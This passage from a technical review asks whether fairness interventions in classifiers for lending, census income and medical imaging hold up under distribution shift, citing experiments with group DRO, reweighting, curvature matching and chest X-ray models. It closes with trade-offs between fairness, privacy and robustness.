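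The constrained Adult models in the table had almost no demographic parity gap and an accuracy of just under 79%. Predicting a low income for everyone would give about the same results, so the models may have done little more than that.

Reweighting is itself a fairness intervention that a bank can apply before training. With 10% women in the training data, shrinkage also reduced the demographic parity gap on Adult from 9.8 points to 8.2. In these experiments, giving the smaller group extra weight helped with a change in group proportions. Also requiring equal approval rates only lowered accuracy.

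### Training for the worst group

To correct the weights, the bank has to know the mix of applicants in the new region. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2020, doesn't need this information. It looks for the model whose worst group does best:

minimise over θ: the largest of the groups' average losses

During training, the procedure keeps a weight for each group and raises it whenever that group's loss is high, so it is a form of reweighting that adjusts automatically. As with worst-group accuracy, the model's result on any mix of the groups will be at least as good as its result on the worst group, as long as the data within each group don't change.

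This makes group DRO both a fairness method and a robustness method. Its fairness criterion is the minimax error from the proofs about poisoning. Unlike risk parity, this criterion gives the bank no reason to treat the better-off group worse unless doing so helps the other group.

The groups can also be combinations of a demographic group and a label, which is how the method deals with spurious correlations. Of the two X-ray models described earlier, group DRO would choose the separation model, because its worst error rate is 15%, compared with 40% for the shortcut model. The separation model's overall error rate is 6.5 points higher than the shortcut model's in a hospital where 90% of patients fit the old pattern, but 21.5 points lower where only 10% do.

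Sagawa and colleagues found the same trade-off on image and language benchmarks. Group DRO greatly improved accuracy in the worst group, usually with a small loss of average accuracy, but only when they also limited how closely the network could fit its training data. Without that limit, a large network can fit every training example in every group, leaving no group with a high training loss for the method to reduce. Later comparisons, including one by Idrissi and colleagues in 2022, found that balancing the groups by resampling or reweighting the data worked about as well as group DRO.

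Simple reweighting also has limits when the smallest group is tiny. In a stress test, Asiaee and Aryan trained on 500 Adult records, only 1% of them from women, and tested on equal shares of women and men. Full reweighting made each of the five women count as much as 99 men. Accuracy was 81.3% with full reweighting, 82.1% with no correction and 82.3% with shrinkage. Accuracy also varied more between runs with full reweighting, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with about half a point for the other two.

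Group DRO's focus on the worst-performing group can make it robust to a new mix of applicants but fragile under poisoning. If an attacker makes a small group impossible to learn, as in the poisoning proofs, group DRO will concentrate on that group.

### Approval rates under every mix

A change in the group proportions also changes how many people a model approves. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, use this to give demographic parity a second meaning. The bank's original model approves 55% of group A and 36% of group B. If group B makes up a share π of the applicants, then

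approval rate = 55% − 19% · π

The approval rate is 51.2% when group B makes up 20% of applicants and 45.5% when it makes up half. As group B's share π goes from 0 to 1, the rate falls by 19 percentage points, which is the demographic parity gap. A model therefore satisfies demographic parity if and only if its approval rate is the same for every mix of groups. Similarly, equal opportunity holds if the approval rate among good payers doesn't depend on their mix of groups.

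Fairness and robustness are the same thing here by definition, but robustness means a constant approval rate, which isn't always desirable. As group B grows from 20% to 50% of the bank's applicants, the share of all applicants who would repay falls from 48% to 45%, and a model with a constant approval rate doesn't adjust to this change.

Demographic parity also doesn't determine the value at which the approval rate stays constant. Taturyan and colleagues want the rate to stay close to a target, such as the unconstrained model's average approval rate. They train 30 logistic regression models on different mixes of groups, then blend the predictions so that the approval rate is near the target for a wide range of mixes. Their main measure, the deployment gap, is the largest distance between the approval rate and the target when the whole population belongs to one group. For the bank's original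 model and a target of 51.2%, the gap is 15.2 percentage points.

The experiments simulated the new mixes by reweighting the test records in Adult and COMPAS. The blended model had the smallest deployment gap in every setting. Two standard methods, a constraint during training and an adjustment afterwards, often made the approval rate less sensitive to the mix but left it far from the target. A version of the blended model with a DRO-style objective had the same problem.

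The results for accuracy were less clear. On COMPAS, the blended model was more accurate than the two standard methods for a given fairness gap. On Adult, the methods' accuracies were within half a percentage point of one another under equal opportunity, but the blended model lost more accuracy than the others under demographic parity. Another method, Shifty, is designed to guarantee fairness when the population changes. Its fairness gaps were very small, but its accuracy on COMPAS was close to 50%, about the same as random guessing.

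Standard fairness constraints can make the approval rate less predictable. When Taturyan and colleagues trained models on Californian census records and tested them on 11 other states, two standard constraint methods reduced the average demographic parity gap from 12.2 points to 7.9 and 4.0 respectively, but the approval rate's largest distance from its target grew from 3.2 points to 5.5 and 6.9.

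### Does a small gap survive new inputs?

Unlike a change in the group proportions, a change in the inputs can make a model unfair even if it was fair in training. In *How Robust is Your Fairness?*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2022) tested this with an ordinary neural network, two established fairness methods, and a new method of their own, curvature matching. The established methods were adversarial debiasing and LAFTR, which works similarly but on the network's internal representation of each person instead of its predictions.

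The experiments used three datasets. The first, Adult, has census records from before 1996, and the test data came from 2015, so the shift over time was real rather than simulated. On the second, networks learned to predict gender from photographs of young celebrities, and the groups were people labelled "chubby" and everybody else. The shifted tests used older faces or heavily compressed images. The third describes neighbourhoods, some of which have high rates of violent crime. The neighbourhoods were grouped by their share of Black residents, and the shift was a small amount of random noise.

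The fairness measure was equalized odds. Wang and colleagues add the differences in the two error rates instead of taking the larger one, so the maximum gap is 200 points:

| | Ordinary network | Adversarial debiasing | LAFTR | Curvature matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, original test data | 15.5 | 5.9 | 12.0 | 4.8 |
| Census, 2015 | 14.7 | 10.2 | 14.8 | 8.2 |
| Young faces | 37.4 | 33.3 | 31.0 | 31.5 |
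| Older faces | 40.5 | 36.5 | 35.9 | 33.3 |
| Young faces, compressed | 43.0 | 35.9 | 37.5 | 33.1 |
| Neighbourhoods | 63.2 | 39.8 | 28.8 | 28.2 |
| Neighbourhoods, uniform noise | 64.2 | 36.8 | 32.2 | 27.1 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that even slight shifts can easily break the fairness that existing methods achieve. That is a fair description of the census results. Adversarial debiasing had a 9.5-point advantage over the ordinary network on the original data but only 4.5 points in 2015, and LAFTR's advantage disappeared. (In a separate comparison, they give the 2015 gap for adversarial debiasing as 12.4 points, which would make its remaining advantage even smaller.)

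The other rows are more encouraging. LAFTR's gap grew by 6.4 points on compressed photographs, but the ordinary network's grew by 5.6, so LAFTR kept most of its advantage. Adversarial debiasing had a larger advantage on compressed photographs than on clear ones. With noise in the neighbourhood data, both methods were still at least 27 points fairer than the ordinary network. The growth in the gap matters to a bank that has promised its customers a particular gap, but the comparison with the ordinary network matters more to a bank that only has to decide whether to use a fairness method. In these simulations, the fairness methods remained fairer than the ordinary network.

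Wang and colleagues measured accuracy only on the original test data, so accuracy under shift is unknown. On the original data, the established fairness methods lowered accuracy by at most 1 point on the census task, by 5 to 6 points on the photographs and by 3 to 4 points on the neighbourhoods.

### Matching how groups respond to change

Most fairness methods make the groups' losses or error rates equal only for the trained model on its training data. If the model or the data then changes, one group's loss may rise much faster than the other's. Curvature matching is meant to address this problem. The curvature of the loss measures how sharply it bends upwards as the network's weights change, and Wang and colleagues found that it was often much larger for the minority group.

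Suppose both groups have a loss of 0.20, with a curvature of 1 in group A and 4 in group B. For a change of size d, the loss rises by about half the curvature times d². If d is 0.5, the loss becomes 0.33 in group A and 0.70 in group B. Curvature matching is a standard fairness method with an added penalty for differences between the groups' curvatures. In the tests above, it had the smallest gap under every shift and was about as accurate on the original data as the other fairness methods.

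Jiang, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Chasing Fairness Under Distribution Shift*, explain why a model's sensitivity to changes in its weights should matter when the data change instead. They show that, for any shift in the data, some change to the weights would affect the model's average loss equally. As with attacks on fairness, the gap between the two groups can then grow by no more than the combined change in their average predictions.

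Their method penalises the demographic parity gap and, for each group, the largest change in the average prediction that a small change to the weights could cause. Its weakness is that a large shift may correspond to a large change in the weights, which the penalty doesn't cover.

They simulated shift by finding the direction in which people's records vary most. The test data followed a bell curve along that direction. The training data came from a narrower bell curve with a different centre, so the networks learned from an unrepresentative slice of the population. In the mildest version, they moved the centre by 1 unit and halved the spread. In the strongest, they moved it by 3 units and divided the spread by 6. The results on Adult, with sex as the group, were:

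| | Mildest shift: accuracy | Mildest shift: demographic parity gap (points) | Strongest shift: accuracy | Strongest shift: demographic parity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 82.1% | 15.1 | 82.1% | 15.2 |
| Demographic parity penalty | 80.6% | 3.8 | 80.6% | 3.7 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 78.8% | 0.8 | 79.0% | 1.3 |
| Weight perturbation method | 78.8% | 0.4 | 80.2% | 1.8 |

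All three fairness methods remained much fairer than the ordinary network on data unlike their training data. The equal opportunity gaps followed the same pattern. Under the mildest shift, the gap was 14.3 points for the ordinary network and 0.1 for the weight perturbation method. However, the fairness methods were 2 to 3 points less accurate than the ordinary network on the shifted data.

The new method from Jiang and colleagues had the smallest gap under the mildest shift. Under the strongest shift, adversarial debiasing had a slightly smaller gap, but the new method was more accurate. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their method's advantage shrinks as the shift grows, and attribute this to its reliance on small changes.

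It is difficult to judge how hard these tests were. The ordinary network did equally well under the mildest and strongest shifts, so tripling the shift apparently did no extra harm. The main results also don't include a test without any shift, so we can't say how much accuracy or fairness each method lost.

### Sampling noise and worst-case audits

A fairness gap can also change because the test happened to include different people. If the bank measured its equal opportunity gap on 1,000 applicants like those in its original table, only about 80 would be good payers from group B, so the standard error of the 10-point gap would be about 5 points. Wang and colleagues' photograph tests used 1,000 images each, so differences of 2 or 3 points between methods may be largely due to chance.

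Ehyaei and colleagues measured this instability in September 2025. They used eight datasets, including Adult, celebrity photographs and applications for home equity credit. In one experiment, they drew 1,000 records, trained a classifier and measured its fairness, then repeated the process 10,000 times. In another, they trained one classifier and redrew only the 1,000 test records. The measured gaps varied widely in both experiments, especially on the credit data.

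They propose an audit that reports the largest gap within a set distance of the observed data. It first calculates how far each person is from the decision boundary, then looks for the most efficient way to widen the gap by moving people across the boundary, within a limit on total movement. In the version they tested, the limit is an average squared distance of 0.01², so for 1,000 applicants the squared distances can add up to at most 0.1.

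Moving someone who is 0.05 from the boundary uses 0.0025 of the limit, which allows 40 such people to cross. If all 40 are approved applicants in group B, which has 200 members, the group's approval rate falls by 20 points. Moving 40 people in group A, which has 800 members, would change that group's rate by only 5 points. The audit therefore puts more weight on members of the small group, even when they are further from the boundary. A group B applicant twice as far away as a group A applicant uses four times as much of the limit but also changes the gap four times as much.

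To test the audit, Ehyaei and colleagues ran 10,000 trials. In each, they drew 1,000 records from the credit data, trained a support vector machine (a standard type of classifier), and compared the audit's worst-case gap with the gap on the full dataset. The worst-case gap was usually larger, as a safe estimate should be. But they measured only fairness, and only for ordinary classifiers, so the experiments don't show whether fairness interventions are usually fragile. A bank could still use the audit to check its own intervention.

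### Which interventions transfer

The best intervention depends mostly on which shift the researcher simulated. When group proportions change, giving the growing group more weight in training improves accuracy if the bank knows the new proportions and has enough records from that group. If the bank doesn't know the new proportions, group DRO limits the error of the worst-performing group but somewhat lowers average accuracy. A demographic parity constraint is a poor choice for this kind of shift unless the bank wants a steady approval rate.

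With noisy, compressed or unrepresentative inputs, models trained with most fairness methods remained fairer than an ordinary network, and training for stability as well as fairness usually helped further. There is little evidence that these models were also more accurate than the ordinary network. When the link between group and label reverses, the choice of fairness measure determines whether the intervention helps. In Makar and D'Amour's X-ray tests, equalized odds helped, but demographic parity made things worse.

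LAFTR lost its whole advantage in only one of Wang and colleagues' tests, the census comparison, where the shift came from twenty years of social change. Fairness interventions may well hold up better under simulated shifts than under real ones.

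## Evidence from census records and hospitals

Records from another state, a later year or a different hospital differ from the training data in many ways at once, including some that nobody thought to simulate. But nobody controls these changes, so when a model does worse, it's hard to say why. *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026) proposes a statistical method for carrying estimates from one population to another and stress-tests it on income records from different US states. Although the method was designed for such shifts, its confidence intervals missed the true value too often in several states, including California and New York.

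Simple arithmetic can at least show which group a move has affected. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, split the fairness gap at a new site into the old gap and the effect of the move on each group:

new gap = old gap + change in group A's rate − change in group B's rate

The gap is group A's rate minus group B's, so it can be negative. An intervention at the old site directly reduces only the old gap. Suppose a bank's unconstrained model approves 10% more of the good payers in group A than in group B, and that moving to a new region lowers the approval rate by 8 points in group A and 1 point in group B:

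| Points | Unconstrained model | Fair model |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in the old region | 10 | 0 |
| Change for group A | −8 | −8 |
| Change for group B | −1 | −1 |
| Gap in the new region | 3 | −7 |

The fair model ends up less fair than the unconstrained one, because the move would have cancelled most of the gap that the fairness constraint had already removed. If the move had taken 1 point from group A and 8 from group B, the gaps would have been 17 points for the unconstrained model and 7 for the fair one, and the fair model would have kept its full advantage. The bounds on fairness transfer limit how large these changes can be, but finding out which case is more common requires data from real sites.

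### Income in other states

The largest source of such data for fairness research is the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau sends to about 3.5 million households a year. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) used it to create five prediction tasks, each with separate data for each state and year from 2014 to 2018. In the main task, a model predicts whether a working person earns more than $50,000.

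Ding and colleagues wanted to replace the Adult dataset, which many of the experiments described above used. Adult has the same $50,000 threshold, but its records date from 1994, when only about 12% of Black people and 11% of women earned that much. A standard logistic regression model is 85% accurate on Adult overall, but 91.4% accurate for Black people and 92.7% for women, because predicting a low income for them is nearly always right. Ding and colleagues rebuilt the dataset with exact incomes and found that enforcing demographic parity reduces accuracy considerably more when the threshold is near $25,000. Experiments on Adult may therefore understate how much fairness interventions reduce accuracy.

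On the new data, they compared unconstrained models, built from many small decision trees, with three interventions. One rewrites the records before training to hide people's group (learning fair representations, or LFR), another adds a constraint during training, and the third sets separate cut-offs afterwards. Before testing any transfer, they compared training one national model with training a separate model for each state. The gap here is the difference between the rates at which the model predicts a high income for white and Black people:

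| | National model: accuracy | National model: gap (points) | State models: accuracy | State models: gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 81.7% | 17.7 | 82.8% | 16.9 |
| LFR | 78.7% | 16.6 | 79.4% | 14.0 |
| Separate cut-offs | 79.2% | 0.3 | 80.2% | −0.6 |

The national averages hide large differences between states. LFR reduced the gap by about 10 points in some states and by almost nothing in others. Separate cut-offs lowered accuracy by less than 1 point in some states and nearly 5 in others.

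Ding and colleagues trained a model in one state, with and without separate cut-offs, and tested it in the other 49. Accuracy and the fairness gap both varied widely, and either could rise or fall. A model that satisfied demographic parity in its training state could have a clear gap in another. Results were similarly unpredictable with equal opportunity and on the other four tasks. The charts plot results state by state, so they don't show whether the intervention helped on average.

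A newer experiment does give averages: the test in which Taturyan and colleagues took Californian models to 11 other states. The accuracies and the equal opportunity results add to the demographic parity gaps given earlier:

| | Demographic parity: accuracy | Demographic parity: gap (points) | Equal opportunity: accuracy | Equal opportunity: gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 75.1% | 12.2 | 75.1% | 8.1 |
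| Constraint during training | 76.0% | 7.9 | 76.3% | 3.6 |
| Adjustment after training | 75.3% | 4.0 | 75.4% | 5.7 |
| Blended model | 76.4% | 5.2 | 76.5% | 2.2 |
| Shifty | 65.1% | 0.6 | 64.0% | 0.3 |

Apart from Shifty, the fair models were at least as accurate in the new states as the unconstrained model and had smaller gaps. These results suggest that fairness and robustness go together, but income differences between states could also explain the gains in accuracy. About 44% of workers in the Californian data earn more than $50,000, a larger share than in most other states. The two standard interventions predicted fewer high incomes in states with many white residents, which alone could make a Californian model more accurate where people earn less. Adjusting the unconstrained model for local incomes might have worked just as well. The accuracy differences are also small, at 0.2 to 1.4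 points, with standard deviations of about half a point across five runs.

The results cover only the new states. They show that the fair models did better there, but not how much accuracy or fairness any model lost when used outside California.

Shifty's tiny gaps are less impressive than they look, because it probably made the same prediction for nearly everybody. In the demographic parity test, its rate of predicting high incomes was as much as 40 percentage points from the target.

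### When the intervention helps some groups more

Tests with only two groups can miss part of an intervention's effect. In *Context matters for fairness*, Ghodsi, Alani and Ntoutsi (2022) used three groups: white people, Black people and everybody else. They trained a linear model on each state's 2019 income data, tested it on data from every other state, and then repeated the experiment with reweighting and a fairness penalty.

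The intervention reduced the differences in error rates, even in states that weren't in the models' training data, but the gap in false positive rates between white and Black people shrank more than the gap between white people and the third group. A bank that monitored only the first gap would overestimate how well its intervention transferred.

Training on national data that excluded the test state gave smaller gaps than training on a typical single state, both with and without the intervention. Together with the results in the first table, this suggests that a bank should fit its model and its fairness intervention locally if it has plenty of local records, and otherwise train on data from as many regions as possible.

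Even the national model with the intervention had large gaps between white and Black people in a few states, including Montana and South Dakota. But the Montana data include only 20 Black workers. If six of them earned more than $50,000, one changed prediction would move their true positive rate by 17 points, so gaps like these may be mostly due to chance.

Small gaps can mislead too. The model trained on data from Puerto Rico had one of the smallest differences in false negative rates, but only because it missed almost all the high earners in every group. Just 12% of the workers in that data earned more than $50,000.

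Ghodsi and colleagues suggest measuring how similar two states' data are before moving a model between them. Similarity is a rough guide at best. North Carolina was the state most like the others and Massachusetts the least like them, yet North Carolina had the larger equalized odds gap, at 35 points against 30. (Like Wang and colleagues, they add the differences in the two error rates.)

Sometimes an intervention makes little difference. In *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026), models trained on data from California predicted who had public health insurance in eight states, including California. Three standard fairness methods gave almost the same results as an unconstrained model in every state. Men and women had similar rates of coverage in the data, so there may have been little disparity to correct.

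The paper's own method was the fairest in all eight states and had the best F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, in five. It did poorly in Florida, Georgia and Texas, where coverage was much lower. One likely reason is that these states had not expanded Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, so a low income was a weaker sign of coverage, which no statistical method could have learned from Californian records.

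### Later years

Models transferred better over time than between states. Ding and colleagues trained models on national data from 2014 and tested them on data from each year up to 2018. Accuracy fell slightly, by a similar amount with and without each of the three interventions. The demographic parity and equal opportunity gaps hardly changed.

The interventions therefore kept their effect on fairness without making the models' accuracy any more or less robust. But four years is a short time, and in Wang and colleagues' comparison of older census records with 2015 data, one fairness method lost its whole advantage. Ding and colleagues do not explain why time mattered less than place. Perhaps the country as a whole changes less in four years than its states differ from one another.

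### Finding out what changed

Hospitals differ in their patients, equipment and diagnostic practices. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to test which of these differences are present when a model trained at one hospital is used at another.

The first step is to draw a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. In the dermatology example, age and sex influence which skin condition a patient has, and all three influence the photographs. The diagram also includes the site, and an arrow from it to the skin condition would mean that patients of the same age and sex tend to have different conditions at the two sites.

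To test for that arrow, the researchers weight the records so that age and sex have the same distribution at both sites, then compare how common each condition is. Without the weighting, the rates could differ just because one site has an older population. They repeat the test for each variable, balancing its causes first.

The diagrams also show that the demographic parity gap stays the same between two sites if the model's inputs have the same distribution at both sites within each demographic group. The equalized odds gap stays the same if this holds among people with the same group and label.

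Schrouff and colleagues tried the tests on two moves. One model learned to recognise skin conditions from cases at 17 US sites and then met 1,843 cases from Colombia. Another used health records from a Boston hospital to predict which intensive care patients would stay for more than three days. They trained it on patients in general units and tested it on patients in cardiac units. The tests found these differences:

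| | Skin conditions, US to Colombia | Intensive care, general to cardiac units |
|---|---|---|
| Age and sex | Median age 44 instead of 40; sex similar | Older patients; 65% men instead of 50% |
| Other illnesses | Not included | Changed |
| Treatments | Not included | Changed |
| Photographs, or test results and vital signs | Changed | No change detected |
| Outcome to predict | Three conditions more or less common | No change detected |

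Neither move met the conditions for a stable gap. The dermatology model had no fairness intervention but looked fair in the US, where its accuracy differed by only 1.05 points between age groups. In Colombia, the difference was 12.86 points. The gap could have grown partly because older patients in Colombia more often had skin conditions that are hard to recognise.

The tests are limited because they compare averages, depend on diagrams that the researchers drew from their own understanding of the problem, and can easily miss a change when there are few patients. Failing to detect a change therefore does not prove that none occurred. The intensive care records also left out the reason for admission, which affects almost everything else about a patient's stay.

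### An intervention that backfired

Schrouff and colleagues then applied a fairness intervention to the intensive care model, adjusting its predictions to satisfy equalized odds between age groups in the general units:

| Largest accuracy difference between age groups (points) | General units | Cardiac units |
|---|---|---|
| Without the intervention | About 7 | About 7 |
| With the intervention | 0.8 | 11.4 |

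The intervention worked almost perfectly in the general units, where the researchers applied it, but it made the model less fair in the cardiac units, where the equalized odds gap rose from 5 points to 16. An adjustment for demographic parity did less harm. The gap was close to zero in the general units and 7.8 points in the cardiac units, slightly more than before.

The original model's errors suggest why. It performed relatively badly for patients aged 45 to 64 in the general units but relatively well for them in the cardiac units. A correction in this group's favour would have closed the gap in the general units but increased the group's advantage in the cardiac units. The mechanism is the same as in the bank example, where the shift would have cancelled most of the gap without any intervention.

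It's only one model in one hospital, but it rules out the comforting idea that fairness at home can at worst do nothing elsewhere. Schrouff and colleagues considered several other remedies, and none of them guaranteed a fair model in the cardiac units:

- A developer can use only inputs that meet the conditions for a stable gap. In the intensive care example, no inputs would have been left. The approach also doesn't work if the site directly affects the outcome.
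- A developer can adapt the model to each new site. This usually requires labelled records from the site and produces a separate model for each one, and some of these methods come with no guarantee.
- A developer can enforce fairness on the original data. This provably transfers in only a few cases, mostly when nothing but the demographic mix changes.

They recommend collecting data early from the places where the model will be used, running the tests before choosing a remedy, and monitoring fairness after deployment.

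### Chest X-rays from six datasets

Yang and colleagues tested far more models and fairness methods. They published a revised version of their 2023 paper as *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024). Most of the models learned from X-rays taken in Boston, and the other five datasets served as new sites:

| Dataset | Location | Images | Aged 80 or over | Fluid around the lungs |
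|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Boston | 357,167 | 15.1% | 20.0% |
| CheXpert | Stanford | 222,792 | 16.0% | 38.6% |
| PadChest | Alicante, Spain | 144,478 | 22.6% | 5.9% |
| NIH | Bethesda, Maryland | 112,120 | 0.9% | 11.9% |
| SIIM | Bethesda, Maryland | 11,582 | 0.9% | Not recorded |
| VinDr | Hanoi, Vietnam | 6,354 | 5.1% | 7.5% |

The models had to detect fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart, or recognise that an X-ray showed no disease. Yang and colleagues compared ordinary training with five other methods. Resampling and group DRO give more weight to groups that are underrepresented or on which the model performs poorly. DANN and a variant called CDANN work much like LAFTR, hiding patients' groups from the network's internal representation of each image. The fifth method, a general technique for improving performance on new data, averages the model's weights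 over the course of training. Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on the Boston data, covering every combination of four tasks, four ways of dividing patients (by age, race, sex, and sex and race together), six methods and 12 settings, with three repetitions of each.

For each of the three conditions, the fairness gap is the difference between groups in the share of patients with that condition whom the model misses. For the "no disease" task, it is the difference between groups in the share of sick patients the model declares healthy.

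In Boston, ordinary models had gaps of up to 30 points between age groups. For enlarged hearts, the gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 or over was 20 points. Group DRO and DANN could close it with little change in AUROC, the probability that the model gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it. But on the "no disease" task, models with smaller gaps in missed disease tended to have larger differences between groups in how well their predicted probabilities matched actual outcomes, which AUROC doesn't measure.

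Models that performed well in Boston generally performed well at the new sites too, but their fairness was much less predictable. For fluid around the lungs, with patients grouped by age, models' fairness gaps in Boston were almost perfectly correlated with their gaps elsewhere (0.98). For collapsed lungs, with patients grouped by sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so the models that were fairest in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five of the 16 combinations of task and grouping, and positive but weak (below 0.5) in another three.

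Another of their examples shows how a gap can appear from nowhere. They trained an ordinary model at Stanford to recognise X-rays without disease and moved it to Boston. The difference between women and men in the share of sick patients it declared healthy grew from 0.1 points to 3.2. That share rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men:

3.2 = 0.1 + 3.9 − 0.8

The model got worse for both men and women, but much more for women. The gap at Stanford was already close to zero, so a fairness intervention there would have had almost nothing to correct.

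### Choosing a model before the move

A hospital that buys a model can rarely test every candidate on its own patients, so the developer has to choose one using data from the original site. Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing, considering only models whose AUROC in Boston was close to that of the best ordinary model. For each rule, they measured how much the chosen model's fairness gap at the new site exceeded the smallest gap among the candidates there, and averaged the results over 42 combinations of site, task and grouping.

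Choosing the model whose internal representation contained the least information about patients' groups worked better than the obvious rule of choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. To measure that information, the researchers froze each model and trained a simple classifier to predict the patient's group from the representation. They chose the model for which the classifier was least accurate.

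This fits Makar and D'Amour's argument about shortcuts, since a model that doesn't encode a patient's age can't rely on a link between age and disease that may not hold in Hanoi. In Boston, models that encoded more demographic information tended to have larger gaps. The correlations were between 0.59 and 0.82 in the five examples Yang and colleagues highlight.

They also compared the training methods by taking the model from each that was fairest in Boston. DANN had the smallest average gap at the new sites. This fairness intervention therefore did better than ordinary training at new hospitals on average, even though a small gap in Boston did not reliably predict a small gap elsewhere.

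It is less clear how much confidence this deserves. The reported p-value for DANN's advantage is about 10⁻¹¹⁷, which a rank test comparing 42 results with another 42 can't produce. The calculation seems to treat 1,000 random resamples of the same results as new evidence. Only the Boston and Stanford datasets recorded race, so all the results about race at new sites come from one site. LAFTR, a similar method, lost its advantage on the 2015 census data.

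Removing demographic information can also be the wrong goal. Sex, for example, directly affects the risk of breast cancer, so a model that ignored it would be less useful. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model's reliance on demographic information should match that information's causal effect, which is hard to measure and may differ between places.

### Newer medical models and systems in use

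Models still often lose accuracy at new hospitals. A 2025 systematic review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, reports that the specificity of some models (the share of healthy patients correctly cleared) fell by as much as 24% on outside data. Sensitivity, the share of sick patients detected, stayed above 85% in most tests. Training on data from several centres helped, much as national data helped in the census experiments. The Stanford example shows that such losses may affect some groups more than others, which would change the fairness gap.

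Many developers now start from foundation models, which are trained on large, varied datasets and then adapted to particular tasks. *Fairness Analysis of CLIP-Based Foundation Models for X-Ray Image Classification* (2025) found that this adaptation increased the differences between age and gender groups in all but one of the models tested. After adaptation, the F1 scores of the least fair model differed by 12.6 points between men and women, compared with 2.5 points for the fairest. These models had no fairness intervention, but a hospital that adapts a fair foundation model to its own patients should check its fairness again. The review *Fair Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) calls keeping fairness-aware models fair on new populations a fundamental challenge and notes that medical foundation models lack comprehensive fairness benchmarks.

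Every comparison in this section of models with and without fairness interventions used stored records. None followed a lender, employer or hospital that was using an intervention, so they can't show how a deployed system affects its own data. For instance, a fairness intervention changes which applicants a bank rejects, and the bank never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

The US Food and Drug Administration had cleared 691 medical devices that use AI by late 2023, most of them for radiology. Yet Yang and colleagues noted in 2024 that the agency didn't require tests on outside data and relied on the developer's own assessment.

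## Evidence on other pairs of desirable properties

Looking at other properties that developers want, such as privacy or truthfulness, can help show whether fairness and robustness are unusually hard to combine. Improving one property often damages others, but in many cases it helps them.

### A conflict in every pair

Cresswell reviewed five properties: fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and uncertainty quantification (having a model report how unsure it is). Each of the ten possible pairs had at least one harmful interaction.

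Privacy can harm fairness, for example. The standard privacy method, differentially private training, limits each record's influence on a model by capping its contribution at every training step and then adding random noise. The records that a model gets badly wrong make the largest contributions, so the cap reduces them most. Suppose a typical contribution is 1 for a record from group A and 4 for one from group B, because the model does worse on group B. A cap of 1 then cuts group B's typical contribution by three quarters and leaves group A's unchanged, so the model learns less about group B, on which it was already less accurate.

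Robustness can harm privacy. Song and colleagues tested six defences against adversarial examples, and all six made it easier for an attacker to find out whose records were in the training data.

A fairness requirement can also hurt the group it is meant to help. A medical model can express uncertainty by listing several possible diagnoses, with a guarantee that the right one is on the list for 90% of patients overall. In some groups, the figure may be only 80%. Requiring 90% in every group fixes this, but it makes the lists for those groups longer. Doctors and other human decision makers are less accurate when they work from longer lists, so those groups may end up with worse decisions.

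Cresswell considered roughly one technique per property and argues that finding so many conflicts with so few techniques suggests they are pervasive. The review looks at both directions for nearly every pair, though it has no example of a fairness method making explanations worse. But searching only for harm can't show how common harm is. Suppose researchers had published 20 independent experiments on each of the 20 directions, and each experiment had only a 20% chance of finding harm. There would still be a 79% chance of at least one example of harm in every direction.

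### Predicting side effects from shared causes

A survey that includes benefits as well as harms gives a more balanced picture. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, short for "systematisation of knowledge", collected published results on what defences against one risk do to other risks. They count fairness interventions as a defence against discrimination, and list these side effects:

| Risk | Effect of a fairness intervention |
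|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | Higher |
| Data poisoning | Higher |
| Membership inference: finding out whether a person's record was in the training data | Higher |
| Attribute inference: working out a hidden characteristic, such as race | Lower, with one exception |
| Distribution inference: working out a fact about the whole training set, such as its share of women | Lower, if the intervention resamples the data |
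| Data reconstruction: rebuilding a person's record from the model's output | Lower, in their own experiment |

Three risks increase, including both attacks on robustness, and three decrease. However, the entry for adversarial examples is based on a single paper, and it doesn't fit well with Rivas and Frank's later experiment, in which a fairness budget hardly changed the damage from an attack.

Duddu and colleagues also tried to predict side effects that nobody had tested. They suspected that most come from overfitting (doing much better on the training data than on new data) and memorisation of individual records. They listed factors linked to these problems, such as the size of the dataset and the distance of records from the decision boundary. For each factor, they noted whether each defence raises or lowers it and whether each risk rises or falls with it. If a defence lowers a factor,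 and a risk goes up when that factor is lower, they predict that the defence will raise the risk.

One prediction was that fairness interventions would make it harder for an attacker to reconstruct data records, because they reduce the differences between groups in a model's outputs that help the attacker. In a test on census records with ten input fields, adversarial debiasing raised the attacker's reconstruction error from 0.85 to 0.95, while the model's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 78.0%. With 20 or 30 fields, the benefit disappeared, as expected.

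A second prediction, about explanations, was also correct. But two correct predictions are not many, and the method's agreement with earlier results is weaker evidence than a correct prediction, because the list of factors came partly from the same literature. Duddu and colleagues warn that their framework shows "correlation and not causation". It also can't predict how fairness affects data poisoning, because the two share no factor on the list. In the proofs and experiments on poisoning, the cause was the extra weight that a fairness requirement gives each record from a small group.

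In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) provide software for testing more of these combinations. Their first results were often unclear. Adversarial training raised the success of attribute inference on census records by only about 2 percentage points, and its effect on photographs of faces was inconsistent, so they couldn't tell whether the defence affects this risk.

### Fairness and privacy

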